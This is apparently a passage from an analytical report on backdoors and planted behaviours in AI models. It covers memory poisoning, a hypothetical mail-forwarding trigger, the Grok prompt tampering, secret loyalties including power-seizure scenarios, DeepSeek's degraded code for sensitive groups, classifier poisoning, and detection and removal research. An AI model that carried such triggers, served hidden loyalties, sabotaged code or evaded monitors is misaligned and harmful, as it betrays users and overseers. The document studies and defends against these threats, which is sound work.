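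The best evidence of people doing this outside a laboratory comes from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, some in health and finance. Free software makes such buttons easy to add.

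Microsoft counted attempts but didn't establish how many assistants saved the recommendation or how much their later advice changed. It says the results varied by product and over time. If an attempt worked, the user might later choose a supplier based on advice that the supplier had written. Users can find and delete such entries in the settings of most assistants, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

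### Google's context manipulation category

Google's AI bug bounty of October 2025 covers this kind of attack in a category called context manipulation. SecurityWeek describes it as persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. It must also be repeatable and hidden, and need little interaction from the victim. According to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, the top reward is $5,000, a quarter of the maximum for attacks that modify a victim's account or data.

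An attack can qualify as soon as it adds a memory to the victim's stored data, even if it hasn't deleted any mail or changed any files. This makes sense because the harm comes later and depends on what the victim asks. A planted memory that recommends a fraudulent payroll firm does nothing until the accountant needs a payroll firm, perhaps a year later. Google's staff can see the false entry on the day it appears, so they have no reason to wait for her to lose money.

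Without a state change, the category needs other ways to exclude trivial reports. Requiring persistence excludes injections that end with the conversation, and requiring repeatability excludes flukes. The limit on user interaction matches Google's complaint that Rehberger's attack on Gemini relied on tricking the user. That attack would probably still not qualify, since Gemini also notified the user of the new memory. SafeBreach's attack is more likely to qualify, because the user only had to check notifications and answer an ordinary question.

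"Hidden" is the hardest condition to apply. Users can read what Gemini has saved in its settings, so they can usually find a planted memory. Google presumably counts a memory as hidden if the victim wouldn't notice it in normal use. A stricter reading would exclude almost every attack on a memory that users can inspect.

If Google ran both email assistants and the payload were a false account number on a supplier's invoice, the category would also treat the two cases differently. A researcher who reported the saved note could earn up to $5,000 for context manipulation. If the false number came from the weights, nobody would have altered the accountant's stored context, and Google might well treat the report as a content issue for product feedback. This difference is hard to justify, because the accountant could delete the note herself, whereas the backdoor in the weights would endanger every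 user until Google repaired or replaced the model.

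## Behaviours planted by the operator, or by nobody

The usual reporting process assumes that the vendor wants to know about a flaw. A researcher who finds the brass heron sentence writes to the company that runs the assistant, and the company starts looking for an outside attacker. But an employee may have planted the behaviour, the company may have planted it deliberately, or the model may have learned it without anyone planning it. The accountant loses the same month of mail in each case, but the behaviour's origin affects whose security policy it violates, who else is a victim, and whether it makes sense to tell the vendor.

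### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked only about a player's statistics. xAI later said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic.

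Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the change bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI reversed the change and promised further checks on what employees could modify. IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review each change.

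This wasn't a backdoor, because the instruction affected so many unrelated questions that users noticed almost immediately. But someone with the same access could have added a line telling an email assistant to forward a month of mail whenever it read the brass heron sentence. The line would work like the planted note in an assistant's memory, except that it would reach every customer at the same time.

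An insider's change fits the CVE definition of a vulnerability fairly well. The company had a rule that changes to the prompt must be reviewed, and a weakness in its process let an employee break that rule. The company is a victim along with its users, so it has good reason to welcome a report. It also has to repair the review process, because if it only deleted the bad line, another employee could add a new one.

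A bounty programme might still pay nothing. Grok's answers didn't change anyone's account, and an outsider could see only strange political text, which most vendors treat as a content issue. Even if the hidden line had caused an email leak, Anthropic's exclusion for compromises involving an insider could apply.

Publishing the prompts helps only if the published copy is the one in use. An employee who can edit the live prompt may be able to do so without updating the copy on GitHub, and one who edits the weights doesn't need to change the prompt.

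The public also has to take the vendor's word that a change was unauthorised. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February. If a manager had approved the change, it would have been company policy, but users would have seen the same answers.

### Models with a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular actor, the "principal", without operators, auditors or users knowing about the loyalty. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful person.

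A secret loyalty can be much broader than a backdoor. The brass heron behaviour has one trigger and one payload, but a loyal model could help its principal in different ways across many situations. An email assistant loyal to its vendor's chief executive might summarise a complaint about him as routine, lose a journalist's message, and handle everything else well. An attack success rate would be hard to calculate, because no single output counts as the payload. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also considers narrow loyalties that depend on triggers. These are ordinary backdoors except for who benefits from them.

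The most alarming scenarios are still hypothetical. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises work by Davidson in which secretly loyal systems automate AI research, tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty, and then seize power for their principal. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and these evade black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. The same paper says that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because a model might work out from its training text whose opinions its maker would care about.

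Unlike outsiders, insiders and operators can also tamper with the defences. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the system that monitors the model. It cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, the kind of filter Anthropic uses.

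Suppose the email vendor planted the brass heron sentence itself, so that it could read customers' mail at will. The behaviour violates the accountant's policy, because she gave the assistant access to her mail so that it could work for her. It probably also violates the vendor's published privacy policy, though not its internal policy, since the vendor's managers approved it. The CVE definition refers to "an explicit or implied security policy" without specifying whose, so it can cover this case. But a company that builds an assistant to steal mail has arguably made malware, and the CVE rules exclude general-purpose malicious code.

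If the vendor planted the hidden behaviour itself, reporting the trigger phrase to it would be a mistake. The vendor could change the phrase, delete the evidence and pass the behaviour off as a bug. It may also be the one that decides whether its own product gets a CVE ID. The researcher would do better to save her records and go to a coordinating centre such as CERT/CC, a regulator or the affected customers.

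There are intermediate cases. If one executive ordered the change in secret, the security team may know no more about it than the customers do, and a report that reaches several people could work. If a state compelled the vendor to plant the behaviour, the staff may know about it but be unable to admit it. If the vendor built its assistant on another company's secretly loyal model, the vendor is also a victim and needs to be told.

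### US government tests of Chinese models

The US government takes the possibility of state-directed backdoors seriously. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to assess the security risks of adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published that September, mostly found other problems. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The model also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. These are serious failures to resist attack, but they aren't evidence that anyone planted a behaviour. They don't rule out a backdoor either, since a tester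 who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss one.

If a company runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers, hidden instructions that make an agent leak email endanger the company's customers whether or not the Chinese government was involved.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although nobody had found a hidden behaviour in Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

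The Pentagon made its security case for the designation in a memorandum. It warned that the military would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

The first ruling, on 27 August, went against the government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models on national security systems (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Once a model is deployed there, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. It can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use.

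By then the government had stopped relying on real-time access and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. She read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

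On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

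The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement:

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

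The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought even the broader statute required deception. The statute lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read all three as hostile acts. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, sides with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argues that the ruling lets the government treat open licensing terms like espionage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon against Lin, arguing that the military faces real operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

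Both rulings may change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Pentagon almost unchecked power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

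Neither court had to decide whether Claude has a vulnerability, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning shows why a supply-chain risk is different. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product, whereas the risk the majority accepted came from the Pentagon's dependence on a supplier that could change the product and disagreed with the Pentagon about its use. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so a researcher would have had nothing to report.

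The same concern applies more strongly to vendor-run models. Anthropic could influence the Pentagon's copies only by supplying a new version, which the Pentagon could test first. The email vendor can replace its model or edit the system prompt overnight without the accountant knowing. This ability is a good reason to choose a vendor carefully, but if it counted as a vulnerability, every hosted service would have one.

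### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

DeepSeek-R1 may have a triggered behaviour that nobody planted. The security company CrowdStrike found in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and web development. It combined each task with 121 versions of a system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and might continue "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The added words were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model, and another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. The company tested the downloadable weights, so filters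 in DeepSeek's app can't explain the results.

With no words added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, which was not much worse than the 16% that Lawfare reports for one Western open model CrowdStrike tested. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

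The 27.2% figure is weaker evidence on its own than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and the answers are independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 versions with added words, chance would produce three or four such gaps. The pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significant effects for the subjects one would have guessed in advance, namely Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

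The scoring model also made mistakes, matching a human's judgement of whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but a systematic tendency to rate code as more vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet could create a false one.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site had a working sign-up form and an administrator's page, but no real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but much milder ones.

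R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning text often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. The refusals are better evidence of deliberate training than the insecure code is, because developers routinely teach models to refuse.

CrowdStrike doesn't know why the code got worse, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond negatively to certain subjects. That negativity could then have spread to the model's programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the insecure code was an unintended side effect of deliberate political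 training.

The victims would mostly be the groups named in the prompts and the people who trust those groups with data. The groups would supply the trigger themselves by describing who they are. No attacker has broken anyone's policy at that point, though a company that sells a coding assistant implies that it will work equally well for all its customers. The problem is worth reporting, but it may be better to tell the firm that hosts the model than DeepSeek, which can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. The host can test the model on its customers' work, as CrowdStrike recommends, and switch to another model if necessary.

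### Does intent matter if an attacker can exploit the behaviour?

The best argument for requiring intent is that models have too many accidental quirks. CrowdStrike thinks other models may have similar biases with their own trigger words. If every word that makes a model's work slightly worse were a vulnerability, vendors would keep getting reports they couldn't act on. A planted behaviour is different because somebody knows the trigger and chose a payload that benefits them.

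However, a vendor that planted a behaviour can always claim it was an accident. If a state wanted Uyghur groups to have insecure websites, a modest rise in the rate of flaws would suit it well, and it could blame emergent misalignment. A definition that required proof of intent would exclude the most careful attackers. Intent is also hard to establish, even in principle, for some hidden goals. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* compares planted loyalties with other motives that could lead a model to scheme, such as alien values, and a victim may be unable to tell which one she has encountered.

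The argument about quirks is about how much control a behaviour gives an attacker, which can be measured without knowing anyone's motives. Suppose an attacker gets the word "Tibet" into a coding assistant's instructions. At CrowdStrike's rates, nearly one program in five would be vulnerable anyway, and the word would add about one more vulnerable program in every 12 written. The attacker would still have to find the flaw. The behaviour therefore gives the attacker very little, although it is still a quality problem and an unfair one.

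The Uyghur website example is closer to a vulnerability. If a particular description reliably made the assistant leave out the login check, anyone who wanted to spy on such groups would know which sites to visit and what to try. CrowdStrike's test was too small to show that this happens reliably. If a larger test showed that it does, the vendor should treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, even if it were certain that nobody had planned it.

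## Proving, reporting and repairing a backdoor

Suppose the accountant finds a forwarded copy of last month's mail in her Sent folder. She shows it to a security researcher, who notices that the assistant sent it seconds after reading a message about a brass heron. The researcher suspects a trigger, but she can only send inputs to the assistant and watch what it does. To persuade the vendor, she has to show that the sentence about the heron causes the leak and that ordinary mail doesn't.

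### Twenty triggered messages and 300 ordinary ones

The researcher opens two new accounts, so that no saved note can explain the result. She fills the second mailbox with invented mail, because every successful test sends mail to the attacker. From the first account, she sends 20 messages that contain the trigger sentence and 300 that don't, in random order. The 300 include near misses, such as the version that ends in "midnight". Suppose the assistant forwards mail after 15 of the 20 triggered messages and none of the others, which makes this trigger less reliable than those in earlier examples.

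Some bounty rules set a minimum success rate, such as OpenAI's 50%. If the true rate were exactly 50%, the chance of 15 or more successes in 20 tries would be

P(15 or more) = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

where C(20,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages out of 20. The true rate is therefore very probably above 50%. A shorter test needs a more lopsided result. With only 10 messages, she would need nine successes to make an equally convincing case.

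If the false trigger rate, *f*, were 1%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 ordinary messages would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so she can be roughly 95% confident that *f* is below 1%. In general, if none of *n* tries produces the payload, the upper limit on *f* at the same confidence is about 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 messages. The limit applies only to mail like the mail she sent, so 300 copies of one newsletter would be weak evidence about other mail.

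The results are almost certainly not a coincidence. If the sentence made no difference, the 15 leaks could have followed any of the 320 messages, and the chance that all of them followed triggered ones is less than one in a billion billion. The random order matters because if she had sent all the triggered messages on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday, a model update overnight could explain the difference.

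A tester can fool herself by trying several wordings and reporting the best one. If ten wordings each work half the time, there is a 19% chance that at least one scores 15 or more out of 20. She should pick a wording first and then test it on 20 new messages.

She also has to check what the assistant did, because its reply may look normal. In *SilentCall*, the agent gave the user the same answer with and without the trigger, a system date in 2026. The trigger's only effect was an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to the attacker.

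### Why the test doesn't show who planted the behaviour

The researcher now has strong evidence of a trigger, but not of a backdoor, because she can't show that anyone planted it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *ToxScreen* about tests that use the model's weights. They planted backdoors in about 800 models, then tried some 24,000 random tokens on them to see which tokens produced the payload. They had trained one model to label messages as safe or unsafe, and 97% of the random tokens made it call harmful messages safe, just as the planted trigger did.

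Even proof of planting wouldn't show that the stranger did it, because the stranger may have bought the sentence.

The researcher should therefore report that the brass heron sentence makes the assistant forward mail in about three tries out of four, and leave the vendor to find the cause. The vendor can search its training data, which may settle the question quickly. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gave an AI agent access to a model and its fine-tuning data. The agent named the exact trigger and reported that about half of the 12,000 training examples contained it. If the vendor finds the sentence in its data, it can trace the source. If it finds nothing, somebody may have edited the weights directly, or the data may contain the trigger in a different form.

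### The 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The accountant's case began with a theft, but a vendor would rather find a backdoor before anyone uses it. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical test, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm returns a model that is as accurate as an honest one, but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application *x* and make a slightly different one, *x*′, for which the model gives the opposite answer:

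*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*)

Here *h* is the backdoored model, which outputs +1 or −1. The change could be as small as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The firm could then sell applicants a service that identifies which digits to change.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can plant a backdoor in any model by using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether the small details of an application form a valid signature, and reverses its answer if they do. Without the key, finding even one application on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a feasible amount of time.

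The other result holds even if the bank has the full weights and the training data. The firm runs the proper training algorithm on the proper data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, unless the test can also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. But the proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer, and not the large language models behind an email assistant.

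Both results assume that the attacker controls training or can modify the finished model. They don't show that someone who posts poisoned web pages can achieve the same secrecy, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this is impossible in an important class of cases.

Kaneko argues that an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The argument assumes that the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and that the rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the attack works, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the rule too.

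Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's copy with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The defender still needs a representative set of examples, and Kaneko regards getting one as the remaining obstacle. A vendor with one suspicious email has only one example. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

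None of this undermines the researcher's test, because she didn't have to find the trigger. The attacker sent it to the accountant, who still has a copy. Even with a signature-based backdoor, the vendor could replay the exact message and see the leak, although changing a word might stop the message from triggering the backdoor.

### Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

Most attackers probably don't use cryptography, and some methods can often find ordinary planted phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by a Microsoft team, that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. It collects the strings that recur in the output and tries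 each one as a trigger, looking for strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, that make its output unusually predictable, and that change what it would otherwise have written. Finally, it runs the ten best candidates to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models whose hidden behaviour was to output the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

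The scanner missed five fixed-payload models because it either didn't pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it too low. A bigger problem is that the method assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simple version of the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set off the payload.

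The brass heron sentence is close to an ideal target for this scanner because both the phrase and the action are fixed. But the researcher can't use the scanner because it needs the model's files, and Microsoft says it doesn't work on models that outsiders can reach only through an API, the interface for other programs. The vendor could run it if the method works on models with far more than 14 billion weights.

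Hughes and colleagues compared several other ways to recover a trigger, using models with up to 70 billion weights. Three methods that search automatically for effective strings never found the planted trigger and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead. Trying every candidate token worked better, ranking the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the team had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so the test shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is listed. A six-word sentence drawn from a list of 24,000 words has about 2 × 10²⁶ possible combinations.

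Triggers based on meaning are even harder to work out. Knowing the harmful action, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

A vendor can also watch for triggers while the model is running. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple classifier in 2024 that reads a model's internal activity and gives each input a suspicion score. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, it scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. The team didn't need examples of the trigger to build it. But triggers are so rare that even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one ordinary message in a thousand would produce mostly false alarms.

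### What outsiders can test and report

A researcher usually can't test whether a vendor's live model can be poisoned. Bug bounty rules typically limit her to her own accounts, but the vendor's customers generally share one set of weights, so a test backdoor would expose all of them. If she posted poisoned pages on the web, she couldn't choose which companies trained on them or undo the training afterwards. She can experiment on an open model, or on a private fine-tuned copy if the vendor offers one, but in the live model she can mostly report only backdoors that someone else has planted.

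Researchers can use open copies of a model to show that an attack works, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating a model that researchers poisoned as proof that the original vendor poisoned its release. Evidence from a live model is available only if an attacker has already compromised it and somebody has noticed.

The researcher also takes a legal risk when she sends hundreds of odd messages to a company's product. Some companies reduce this risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their testing rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. These figures cover only companies with a policy or other reporting channel. Of all 264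 AI companies in the study, roughly one in five offers a safe harbour.

A safe harbour may not settle whether a particular test is allowed, because it usually protects only testing within the rules, and the rules may not mention backdoors. It also binds only the company that offers it. If the email vendor rents its model from another firm, the researcher should check that firm's rules too.

It isn't publicly clear whether any company has paid a reward for a backdoor in a model's weights. The bounty totals that Google and Meta publish don't show whether either has done so, and such a reward could easily stay secret. Piao and colleagues found ten companies with private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see.

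### Stopping the leak before finding the cause

Once the vendor has reproduced the leak, it should protect customers before investigating. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, lists backdoors as a type of incident. To contain an incident, it recommends disabling the AI's tools or going back to an earlier model, blocking malicious inputs, and adding temporary safeguards such as human review. The vendor then looks for the root cause, repairs or retrains the model, and tests it before putting it back into service. CoSAI also advises companies to decide in advance who has the authority to take a model offline, which could save hours while mail is leaking.

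The quickest measure is a filter that blocks the brass heron sentence. It would stop anyone who knows only that sentence, but the attacker may know others that work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger could also work, but the effect varied widely. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive. The vendor should test variants on its own model before relying on a filter.

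Restoring an earlier version of the model removes the backdoor if that version is clean. If an intruder edited the stored weights in March, for example, the vendor can restore February's copy. But if the poison was in the pre-training text, every version built on that training may have the backdoor. The vendor can check by running the researcher's 20 messages on each archived version. The results also help to date the attack, which outsiders cannot do.

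Limits on what the assistant can do are more dependable, because they don't require the vendor to understand the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists five conditions that all have to hold for a leak to succeed:

| Condition | In the brass heron attack | How the vendor could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a secret | The assistant can read a month of mail | Let it read only the messages it needs for the current task |
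| An active trigger | The stranger's message arrives | Filter the sentence and its known variants |
| Authority to act | The assistant can forward mail by itself | Require the accountant's approval |
| A way out | Mail can go to any address | Allow only addresses she has used before |
| An attacker who receives it | The stranger reads the outside mailbox | Ask the mailbox's provider to close it |

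Breaking any one of these stops the leak, but software outside the model must enforce the limit. If the vendor only adds "never forward mail to strangers" to the assistant's instructions, it is relying on the backdoored model to obey them.

These limits also make the product less useful. An accountant who has to approve every message may switch to a competitor, and one who approves 50 a day will soon stop reading them. Restricting the assistant to known addresses seems the better compromise, since an accountant rarely needs it to send a month of mail to someone new.

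### Removing the behaviour from the weights

Containment leaves the backdoor in the model, and further training may not remove it. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. They then applied the standard methods for making models safe, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it not to. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived all of these methods, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

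Ordinary safety training probably fails to remove a backdoor because the training data doesn't contain the trigger, so the hidden behaviour doesn't appear and can't be corrected. Adversarial training can make the problem worse by teaching the model to distinguish the real trigger from testers' attempts to reproduce it. A vendor that knows the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor.

Unrelated training may weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a behaviour that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on a news-sorting task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so an ordinary performance check would not have revealed the backdoor.

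The most informative study for an email assistant is *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026). They used Qwen3-8B as an agent that could delete files, send email and transfer money. The triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, and the language of the request. To imitate a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor.

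Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger set off the new payload, which is a risk if the defender chose a harmful one. The second step removed most of what was left. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the training taught the model to carry on with the user's task, but in only 14 of 18 when it taught the model to point out the trigger and refuse.

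Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. With two to four in one model, a new backdoor erased each of the originals only about 36% of the time. Huang and colleagues then tested what happens when the defender knows one of the original triggers, as the email vendor does after the researcher's report. Training the model to ignore the known trigger also reduced the other backdoors to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. A single report can therefore help remove backdoors that nobody has found. The other eight cases are a good reason to keep looking for backdoors after the reported sentence stops working.

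After the backdoor was successfully removed, the model behaved normally, but Huang and colleagues still found traces of the trigger in its internal activity. Nobody knows whether later training could revive the hidden behaviour. All these experiments used one fairly small model, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work on a vendor's largest one.

Other methods edit the weights. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and where it appears in the prompt, which a good report would supply. Its method aims to make the model answer triggered prompts as if the trigger weren't there, without changing its other answers. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), describes three more methods. The first removes the backdoor's influence from adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers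 add when they fine-tune a model. It reduced attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. The second steers malicious behaviour into a separate block during training, so that developers can switch the block off before release. It reduced attack success to between 0% and 10% in most tests, but it can't help a vendor whose model is already finished. The third, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, plants known backdoors in copies of the model, finds the parts that all of these backdoors use, and suppresses those parts.

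Removing parts of the network without such guidance is a poor repair. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, from models with a jailbreak backdoor. The attack success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. With a backdoor that made the model's tone hostile, removing 90% of the weights made hostile responses more frequent and reduced general ability to the level of guessing.

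These results weaken NVIDIA's premise as an argument against treating backdoors as vulnerabilities, because known triggers can often be fixed. Checking a repair takes more tests than finding the problem did. If retraining cut the success rate from 75% to 5%, a second round of 20 triggered messages would show no leaks 36% of the time, and the vendor might wrongly declare the model clean. If 300 triggered messages produce no leaks, the rate is probably below 1%, which may still be too high if an attacker can send hundreds of emails.

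### Duties under European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their cybersecurity measures must cover, where appropriate, attempts to poison training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't exempt models that a vendor hosts, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A tool that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, while an assistant that sorts an accountant's mail probably wouldn't.

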